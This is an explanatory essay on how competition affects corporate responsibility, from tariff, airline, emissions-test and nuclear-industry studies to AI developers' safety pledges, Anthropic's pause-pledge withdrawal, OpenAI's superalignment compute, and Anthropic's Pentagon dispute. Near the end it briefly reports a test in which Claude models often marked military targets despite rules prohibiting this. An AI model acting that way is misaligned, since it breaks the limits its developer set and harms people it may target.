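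Both this finding and the average cut that Bansal and colleagues found can be true if firms cut CSR in response to the general slump but protected it from an additional shortage of credit. Flammer and Ioannou compared companies that had debts falling due with companies that did not, so their comparison would show no difference if both groups cut CSR by the same amount because of the recession.

The direction of causation between CSR and financial strength is also unclear. In a study of 963 American firms during the financial crisis, DesJardine, Bansal and Yang found that strategic social and environmental practices did more than tactical ones to limit a firm's losses and speed its recovery. If so, the practices may have helped some firms stay strong enough to keep them. Neither study shows what happens when a practice puts one firm behind its rivals, because a recession hurts almost all firms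 at once.

### When tariffs fall

Firms sometimes respond to competition by doing more for society. *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Flammer, 2015) examined 34 large cuts in American import tariffs from 1992 onwards. The average cut halved the tariff, from 2.6 to 1.3 percent of the goods' value, exposing American manufacturers to cheaper foreign rivals.

Flammer matched 254 firms in the affected industries with 254 similar firms in industries without a cut. She then compared how much each group's CSR changed between the three years before the cut and the three years after it. Because this method compares each firm with its own past, lasting differences between firms, which had undermined earlier studies, cannot explain the result. A general trend towards more CSR cannot explain it either, because it would affect both groups.

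Flammer measured CSR by counting the "strengths" that KLD, which rates firms for ethical investors, had awarded to each firm. A firm might earn one for good retirement benefits or for using clean energy. The average firm had 1.75 strengths before the tariff fell. The tariff cut raised this by 0.3 to 0.4, or 18 to 23 percent, and most of the increase appeared only after two years. The table shows who benefited from the increase.

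| Who benefits | Added strengths per firm | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 0.173 | 47% |
| Customers | 0.134 | 37% |
| The environment | 0.057 | 16% |
| Society at large | 0.001 | 0% |

More than four fifths of the increase went to people who work for the firm or buy from it. The weapons filter mainly protects strangers, so it belongs in the last row, where competition had no detectable effect. The true effect could be as high as 0.085, but that would still be only half the increase for employees.

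The effect was also more than twice as large in firms that sell to the public as in other firms. This would make sense if shoppers care more about good conduct than industrial buyers do, but Flammer warns that the difference may instead reflect stronger foreign competition in consumer goods.

Flammer could not observe motives. Her results fit the view that firms use CSR to stand out from rivals, and she quotes General Electric's chief executive as saying that the company's environmental programme had been about business from the first day. But a manager who had always wanted to treat staff better might also find it easier to get funding once foreign competition gave the board a commercial reason to agree.

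The study is also weak evidence about persistence, because a firm entered the sample only if KLD rated it both before and after the tariff cut. The sample therefore leaves out any firm that competition put out of business within a year. KLD also covered mostly large firms, and it included the members of a stock index that selects companies partly for their social record. Smaller manufacturers with thinner profits may have responded differently.

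### Competition law and patient investors

Ding, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Competition laws, ownership, and corporate social responsibility*, reached a similar conclusion with data on about 1,300 firms in 42 countries between 2002 and 2010. They used an index, built by other researchers, that scores each country's laws against cartels, harmful mergers and the abuse of market power, and tracked how firms' CSR changed when those laws became stricter. An earlier version, *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2020), reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in strictness went with a rise of about five points in a firm's CSR score, which averaged about 50.

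The increase was smaller in firms whose large shareholders included hedge funds or private equity funds, which tend to want quick returns, than in firms with more patient institutional investors. It was also smaller in firms that struggled to raise money. Both results support the idea that an AI developer's backers and cash reserves affect how it responds to competition. Family-controlled firms also responded less, perhaps because they already had close ties to their workers and customers.

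A country that strengthens its competition law may also be changing in other ways that encourage CSR. Ding and colleagues controlled for many such changes, including new CSR regulations, and their estimate barely changed. The CSR scores are a more serious problem. In the 2020 version, one third of the overall score came from eight indicators of CSR strategy, such as whether a company had a CSR committee and whether it published a CSR report, so a company could improve its score considerably by holding meetings and publishing documents.

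### More good works, and no less harm

Flammer counted only strengths, so her results cannot show whether firms also became less harmful. Dupire and M'Zali (2018), in *CSR Strategies in Response to Competitive Pressures*, also looked at the "concerns" in the KLD ratings. A company can earn both a strength for clean energy and a concern for substantial emissions in the same year. Dupire and M'Zali found that competitive pressure led firms to do more good works without necessarily reducing the harm they caused.

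As in Flammer's study, employees and customers gained more than outsiders did, and the effect was larger in firms that sell to the public. In heavily polluting industries, competition led firms to neglect environmental initiatives, possibly because they found it cheaper to appeal to customers in other ways.

Dupire and M'Zali found no significant relationship between changes in competition and changes in corporate social responsibility (CSR). They attribute this to CSR changing little from year to year, but it could also mean that competition is not the cause. Flammer did find a change after a sudden shock, which makes the increase in good works more credible, but the finding that harm stays the same has no similar support.

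An AI developer could show the same pattern by publishing more safety research and funding more academic grants while releasing models as quickly as before. Counting its safety initiatives would then mislead people about the danger.

### Passengers want safe aircraft

Injury and accident records are harder to improve through publicity than ratings are. The evidence on employee safety again favours competition. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* describes a study in which firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and had lower injury rates. Workers usually know when a colleague gets hurt, and they can look for a safer employer.

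Airlines are a useful test because safety failures can kill their own customers. Until 1978, the American government set fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. It then let airlines compete, while the Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate safety. Many people feared that airlines would spend too little on maintenance. But *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) examined industry-wide accident rates and found no decline in safety after deregulation, and weak evidence of an improvement on the earlier trend.

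Although competition in general had not made flying more dangerous, a lack of money may have made particular airlines less safe. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used data on 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and more minor safety incidents. The relationship was strongest among the smaller carriers.

Managers of an airline that is short of cash know that a crash would frighten passengers away, but they have wages to pay this month, and the crash may never happen or may happen after they have left. The value that managers put today on a future loss ($d$ in the business case above) falls when the firm might not survive long enough to suffer it. Passengers can't easily correct this, because they see the fare and not the maintenance records.

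The evidence is a correlation, and bad management could cause both losses and accidents. Later data also suggest that safety doesn't always rise with profits. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that, in Peter Madsen's study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent for every 10 percent that an airline's performance differed from its profit goal, in either direction.

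A manager slightly short of a target has the most to gain from a small saving, because the saving could be enough to meet the target. A manager far below the target would miss it anyway. If that explains Madsen's result, a profitable company with demanding targets might be a greater safety risk than its healthy finances would lead one to expect. Publicly listed AI developers now face such targets every quarter.

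### Drivers want to pass

Customers have little interest in safety when they buy a vehicle emissions test. Many American states require drivers to have their cars tested, often at a private garage. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, while other people breathe most of the pollution, so most drivers would prefer a garage that passes their car.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York state. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The state limited what garages could charge, so they could not simply compete by offering higher quality at a higher price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* concludes that competition encourages illegal leniency, especially when firms cannot compete freely on price.

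A high pass rate is only indirect evidence of cheating, because garages with many rivals might have customers with cleaner cars. The response to a change in the law is harder to explain without cheating. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder looked at cars that would have passed under an old emissions limit but were likely to fail under a stricter one. More than half of them passed as soon as the state introduced the new limit. The number of results also dropped sharply just above the legal limit, as one would expect if inspectors were altering borderline results so that cars passed.

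A law and an official test were not enough to make these garages strict. A driver and a garage can both gain from a false result, and the people who would object are not involved in the test. In contrast, airlines and their passengers both want safe flights, even if passengers can't see whether they are getting them.

The airline and garage studies therefore suggest different remedies. Better information about safety would help airline passengers choose, but it could make the problem worse at the garages. Drivers who knew more about each garage's pass rate would find it easier to choose the most lenient one.

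### Self-regulation without inspectors

When customers do not reward safety, companies can try to hold one another to a common standard. The American chemical industry tried this after gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in December 1984. The disaster damaged the reputation of companies that had nothing to do with it. At the end of the 1980s, the Chemical Manufacturers Association required its members to join Responsible Care, a programme with codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies.

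During the programme's first decade, members assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. They did not have to admit independent inspectors, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, with other chemical companies. It used the toxic emissions that more than 3,000 plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, adjusted for each plant's size and the toxicity of its chemicals. Members started out polluting more than comparable companies and then improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that a code without sanctions is vulnerable to companies that want a good reputation without doing the work.

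This study covered only pollution and used emissions figures that plants reported themselves. Membership seems to have reduced accidents. In two papers published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16 percent but cut its accidents by roughly two thirds.

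If both estimates are right, who is harmed could plausibly explain the difference. An explosion stops production and can injure staff, so much of the harm falls on the company, whereas toxic emissions drift over the neighbours. The programme may have helped managers do what was already in their companies' interest, while making companies look responsible enough to do less where the benefit went to outsiders. A safety programme shared by AI developers could likewise reduce embarrassing chatbot failures without making a catastrophe less likely.

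### Hostages of each other

The American nuclear industry set up a much stricter system after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. The electricity companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how it worked, based largely on interviews and documents from inside the industry.

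INPO inspected every plant with teams of its own staff and experienced people from other plants. The teams watched operators at work, compared what they saw with INPO's standards and graded the plant. INPO kept the grades from the public, but at a yearly meeting it let the chief executives see how one another's plants had done. An executive whose plant had a poor grade then had to face colleagues who knew that an accident there could close their own plants.

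Embarrassment did not always work. INPO's inspectors had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the board a severe criticism of the company's management, and the top executives soon left. Rees thought that INPO's influence depended partly on the commission, because a company that ignored its peers could expect trouble with a regulator that had the power to close its plant.

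Emergency shutdowns, a common measure of how well a reactor is run, fell by more than half during the 1980s. However, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and there were no American reactors outside the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to compare with its members. Rees's book is much better evidence of how INPO pressured companies than of how many accidents it prevented.

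INPO was stricter than Responsible Care because it inspected its members and had a regulator behind it, whereas both industries had a shared reputation to protect. After Bhopal, each chemical company had reason to want the others to behave better but could not see whether they did. INPO's inspections showed nuclear executives which companies were falling short, and the executives' disapproval could lead to action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Without inspection, a shared reputation mainly encourages companies to let others do the work, since a careless member benefits from the industry's good name as much as a careful one.

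The two industries also differed in how much their members competed. In the 1980s, most nuclear operators were local monopolies with state-controlled prices, and they could usually pass safety costs on to customers. They had nothing to gain from another operator's delay and little reason to keep safety lessons secret. INPO's members faced hardly any competitive pressure, so its early success is not an example of companies resisting that pressure.

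From the late 1990s, about half of American nuclear reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared these reactors with those that had not changed hands. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and it improved on some measures. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so an owner in a competitive market has a strong reason to avoid the faults that stop it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still oversaw the new owners, so the study can't show how they would have behaved without that oversight.

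### How far AI resembles these industries

Some of AI developers' customers want safety, and others want leniency. A hospital that uses a chatbot wants safe advice, much as passengers want a safe aircraft. A researcher whose harmless question is blocked by a weapons filter is more like a driver whose car has failed inspection, and may look for a less strict model. Many chatbots have a free version, so developers can't compete for those users by cutting the price. Like garages with capped inspection fees, they may compete on leniency instead.

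The garages also illustrate a risk of outside audits. If a developer can choose and pay the people who test its models, the testers have to compete for its business, and a strict one may lose it. Nuclear operators could not switch to a more lenient alternative to INPO because INPO had no competitors. Advocates of a standards body for AI would have to decide who picks the inspectors, as well as what they inspect.

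A few companies build most of the leading AI models, and a disaster at one could bring public anger and strict laws on all of them, as a nuclear accident could for reactor operators. But American AI developers do not need a licence for each model, whereas every nuclear company in the United States needs one for each reactor, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke. A foreign rival, or a new company that has never joined the group, could also ignore the other developers' disapproval.

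INPO could grade plants partly because minor faults happened often enough to count. AI developers can also measure some failures, such as the share of test attacks that get past a filter, but it is harder to know whether fewer such failures mean a lower chance of catastrophe. Airlines and reactor operators have long records of small faults and the accidents that followed from them, whereas AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes.

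The pressure in these studies was also mild compared with a race. A tariff cut of 1.3 percentage points can make foreign goods slightly cheaper, and an American manufacturer has years to respond by treating its staff and customers better. Flammer's manufacturers took about two years to show a clear increase in CSR, whereas the whole race in Gan's scenario lasts 18 months.

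## Public-interest pledges by AI developers and what became of them

Between 2023 and 2026, leading AI developers made several promises to protect people who were not their customers. Anthropic promised to stop developing models that it could not make safe, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling future systems, and sixteen companies made commitments to the White House. The companies justified all of these promises by the public interest, so that stated reason alone cannot explain why some lasted much longer than others.

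### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first frontier safety frameworks, in September 2023. It committed to adding stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model reached a set level of danger, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Each set of safeguards belonged to an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, because it did not yet know what more capable models would require.

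The policy also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy. The pledge would mainly have protected people outside the company, none of whom could enforce it.

Anthropic hoped that its example would start a "race to the top", in which developers compete to improve their safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced a much-revised policy, explains how the company had expected this to work. Other developers would follow with similar policies, which would in time become industry standards or laws. If a model reached a dangerous level, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act as well. Governments would be helping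 to provide the most demanding safeguards by the time those were due. Anthropic also expected its staff to make faster progress on safeguards if they could not launch a model without them.

The race to the top did happen for written policies and for some of the cheaper safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's, and some companies built filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic gives its own policy some of the credit. But the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's rivals had more than one reason to write them.

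### Why the filter stayed and the pledge went

Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's executives described pressure from rivals, but the company also blamed the difficulty of telling when a model had become dangerous. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with human volunteers gave ambiguous results and took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

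Anthropic was also disappointed that governments were prioritising competitiveness and growth, and it saw little progress towards federal safety rules. Some of the higher safeguards might be impossible without government help. The company cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, found that protecting a model from the world's most capable cyber-attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

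Anthropic kept the weapons filter. It had built its classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard, switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and continued to work on them. Anthropic had adopted the filter and the pause pledge under the same policy and for the same stated reason, so its motives were probably similar, but the costs were very different. The company said it had been able to adopt the ASL-3 safeguards on its own "at reasonable costs".

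Anthropic's handling of uncertainty also depended on how burdensome each measure would be. When it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, because an unnecessary filter is a relatively small burden. An unnecessary pause would be a far larger one, so Anthropic treated the same uncertainty as a reason to withdraw the pledge.

A developer could also withdraw such a pledge without caring any less about outsiders. Suppose a pause would cost it \$30 billion, with no commercial benefit. The pause would spare outsiders \$200 billion of expected harm if rivals paused too, but only \$20 billion if they carried on. Let $q$ be the chance that rivals follow. A developer that gives outsiders' losses a fifth of the weight of its own ($\delta = 0.2$) pauses if

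$$0.2\,[200q + 20(1-q)] \ge 30,$$

which requires $q$ to be at least 0.72. In 2023, a developer that believed in the race to the top might have put the chance at 80 percent and made the pledge. If it thought the chance was only 20 percent by 2026, it would withdraw the pledge, with the same $\delta$ throughout. In this example the pledge is fragile because it depends on other companies. A purely strategic developer, with $\delta = 0$, would never have made it.

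### The argument over version 3.0

Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, called such retreats a "moving goalpost". The index recommends that Anthropic reverse its retreat on pausing. There is a good argument for this position, since a pause pledge matters most when rivals are racing and governments are doing little, the same conditions Anthropic cited when it withdrew the pledge.

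In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the change, Holden Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had never made so binding a commitment. The company could always revise the policy, and it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought the promise was binding.

If he is right, Anthropic broke its word less than its critics suggest, but its pledge was also less likely to start a race to the top. In the University of Chicago model, rivals slow down only if they find the leader's commitment credible, and a rival that had read the warning had little reason to rely on Anthropic's commitment.

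Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this because it would have undermined the purpose of the policy. Doing so would have kept the pledge in name, and anyone counting surviving pledges would have recorded a success. Anthropic instead withdrew the pledge openly, which at least let outsiders see what had changed.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do from those it thinks the whole industry needs. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but says these goals are not hard commitments. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, including any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. Outside experts must review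 these reports in some circumstances, but the models Anthropic had in February 2026 did not yet require outside review.

There has been little time to test these newer promises. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July 2026. A revision need not weaken a policy, but if a company can rewrite its promises every few weeks, outsiders need to keep checking them.

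### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team led by Jan Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work on "superalignment", its name for the problem of keeping AI systems under human control when they are much more capable than people. OpenAI warned that such systems could lead to human extinction. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

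OpenAI's 20 percent pledge was hard to check, even though it sounded much more exact than a promise to pause when safeguards are not "adequate". OpenAI did not say how much computing power it had secured or how it would spread the share over the four years, and outsiders could not see how much the team was using. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would have become a smaller share of the company's total as that total grew. If the total had doubled every year, a fifth of the original amount would have been 2.5 percent of the total after three years.

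The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024), Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never come close to providing the promised share. His sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot verify his account without OpenAI's internal records.

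In August 2024, Altman said that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. OpenAI had originally set the 20 percent target for research with distant benefits. It could now also count work that stops a chatbot from giving offensive answers. Such work helps to sell the product but may do little to control a system more capable than its makers. OpenAI could therefore meet the target with safety work that brought commercial benefits sooner.

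The superalignment team had to compete with OpenAI's product teams for chips. Its leaders knew whether they were getting their share, but they could only complain or leave if they weren't. Leike left and joined Anthropic within weeks. Neglecting the promise therefore lost OpenAI a researcher to a competitor, as the business case's recruitment argument would predict, but that loss was not enough to save the team.

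### A clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

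An altruistic developer could have a good reason for such a clause. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's model, a strict filter at OpenAI protects fewer people and still inconveniences honest users. This holds only if the rival's model is as capable and as easy to obtain. OpenAI would make that judgement itself, at a time when loosening the filter would help it win back customers.

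The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also weak when the rival is reckless. Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 99 percent of test attacks, and a rival releases a similar model whose filter stops 40 percent. OpenAI could meet the requirement with a filter that stopped 41 percent. If every developer had the same clause, the least careful one would set the minimum for all, unless the other conditions prevented this.

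OpenAI must announce any adjustment, which gives staff, customers and regulators a chance to object. The clause also specifies in advance when OpenAI might relax its safeguards, so the company could do this without breaking a promise. Anthropic's pause pledge offered more protection but did not last under the conditions that OpenAI's clause allows for. A promise with an exception for reckless rivals may formally remain in place longer because it requires less of the company when rivals are reckless.

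### Two limits on military use

In the same week that Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge, it refused to drop two restrictions on how the American military could use Claude.

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September, the department insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarises a petition Anthropic later filed in court. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding each time.

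Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) draws on a court opinion to describe what happened next. On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept the department's terms. Anthropic refused two days later, putting at risk a contract worth up to \$200 million. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation barred the department's contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

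Anthropic gave a different reason for each restriction. It thought that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger American troops as well as civilians. It believed that mass surveillance of Americans would violate their fundamental rights. The weapons argument is partly about product quality and could stop applying as models improve. The surveillance argument is moral and would apply equally to a perfect model, and most of the people it protects are not Anthropic's customers.

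### What the refusal cost

The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 as \$16.3 billion, or about \$90 million a day, so the contract was worth little more than two days' revenue. Government agencies provided less than one percent of the company's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

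The designation was more expensive. Anthropic estimates that it lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A loss of \$2 billion to \$5 billion would equal 3 to 7 percent of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The dispute could also put off other buyers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of customers delaying purchases or demanding extra protection in their contracts.

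Anthropic may also have benefited from the dispute. Defence officials believed that Amodei was trying to appeal to his own employees and to like-minded engineers at rival companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026) describes several scientists and engineers who resigned over Google's growing military work. But a few recruits would have to be exceptionally valuable to make up for billions of dollars in lost sales. Anthropic's revenue also kept growing, by about 45 percent in the third quarter according to Mowshowitz, but we don't know how fast it would have grown without the dispute.

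The department had alternatives to Anthropic. Dennis lists Google, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia as companies whose models the department can use on classified networks. A developer's refusal protects fewer people when a rival will do the work instead.

However, some of those rivals have similar written limits. Google's agreement rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contracts also exclude mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Anthropic's stand may have made such terms easier for others to obtain, or the rivals' terms may leave more to the government's judgement. OpenAI says companies should help inform decisions about military use but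 not make them alone.

### What Anthropic does, not why

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how each side could win one case. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation made under the law that concerns threats from an "adversary". She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by trying to make an example of it. On 25 September, a federal appeals panel in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law, which covers manipulation by "any person". The majority accepted that the restrictions built into Claude could interfere with military operations.

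The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions, but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On this reading, an altruistic motive gives a supplier no protection. A military planner who needs a model to work has the same problem whether the maker refuses out of conscience or for profit. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that the law did not let the government blacklist a contractor for being open about its restrictions and enforcing them honestly.

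On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The September ruling remained in force while the court considered the request. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Pentagon's technology chief said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

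Anthropic has kept the two limits for months after learning the consequences. This is evidence that a public-interest commitment can survive commercial pressure. But the pressure came from a customer that Anthropic could lose without slowing its research or falling behind its competitors, whereas a pause would have put its lead at risk. Anthropic had also already given up its other restrictions on the department.

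Written limits also do not guarantee that a model will follow them. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* describes a November 2026 test in which Claude models often marked military targets in images, although Anthropic's rules prohibit using Claude to build targeting software.

### Four companies, the same retreat

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more companies. The institute is a non-profit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. For the Summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine developers, using 37 indicators in six areas. Five of the companies also answered its survey. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, using their own weightings of the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. The maximum overall score is 4.3.

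| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute's best grades for safety frameworks are higher than its best grades for existential safety, which covers plans and research to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Writing a framework takes less work than showing that a future system will be safe. The institute also found that five American developers had published or expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked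 numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear decision-maker.

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and some cited competitors. These companies have very different owners. Google and Meta make large profits from advertising, a foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and Anthropic's founders hold most of the votes. Since such different companies backed away from the same kind of pledge, the burden of keeping it and the competition among them seem to explain the retreat better than any one company's motives.

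Companies have reasons to dispute their grades. Google DeepMind objected in July 2025 that an earlier edition left out some of its safety work. The 2026 index gives credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, and a careful developer might decline to do either. The institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. The finding about pause pledges does not depend on these choices, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

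According to the index, Anthropic and OpenAI have since supported the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. All of them would do so only if other leading companies, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Such an agreement would remove most of the competitive disadvantage that made a unilateral pledge hard to keep. Developers did pause some training in the summer and autumn of 2026, but this followed incidents with their own systems.

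### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine others joined over the following year. The companies promised, for example, to test their models before release, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it.

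*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke these commitments down into specific actions and scored the sixteen companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little above 50 percent. On model weight security, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

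A zero here means that the company had published nothing that earned a point, not that it leaves its weights unprotected. A security team may not want to tell thieves how its defences work. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to guard their weights, because a stolen model could let a rival avoid years of expensive work. The low score is therefore poor evidence that companies neglect promises made in the public interest. It does show how hard such promises are to enforce, since neither the public nor the White House could tell from the published record whether those eleven companies had kept this one.

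### Too altruistic, or too expensive?

If competition leads developers to drop promises because they are altruistic, Anthropic's limits on military use should have been among the first dropped. They had less commercial support than the weapons filter, and the government punished Anthropic for keeping them. The table compares these limits with the other promises by Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Promise | Cost compared with rivals | Can outsiders notice a breach? | Outcome by late 2026 |
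|---|---|---|---|
| Pause without adequate safeguards (Anthropic) | Possibly its place among the leaders | Hard to tell | Withdrawn |
| 20 percent of computing power for superalignment (OpenAI) | A large share of scarce chips at first | No | Team dissolved, target redefined |
| Safeguards at ASL-3 (Anthropic) | Moderate | Users can test the filter | Kept |
| Regular risk reports (Anthropic) | Low | Yes, if a report fails to appear | In place since February 2026 |
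| Two limits on military use (Anthropic) | Billions of dollars, by its own estimate | The department would know | Kept |

Both failed pledges would have taken time or computing power away from building better models, where developers compete most directly. The others mainly cost money, which is easier to recover than a lost lead. Whether developers kept a pledge seems to have depended on what they had to give up as well as how much.

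Anthropic's surviving promises are ones that outsiders could easily notice it breaking. If it had accepted the Pentagon's terms, Hegseth could have announced it the same day. By contrast, OpenAI's superalignment team could run short of chips for months before the public heard about it. Enforcement explains less of why Anthropic's promises survived than one might expect, since no outsider could make the company keep its filter or its military limits when it adopted them, and the Pentagon, the most powerful customer in the country, wanted the limits removed.

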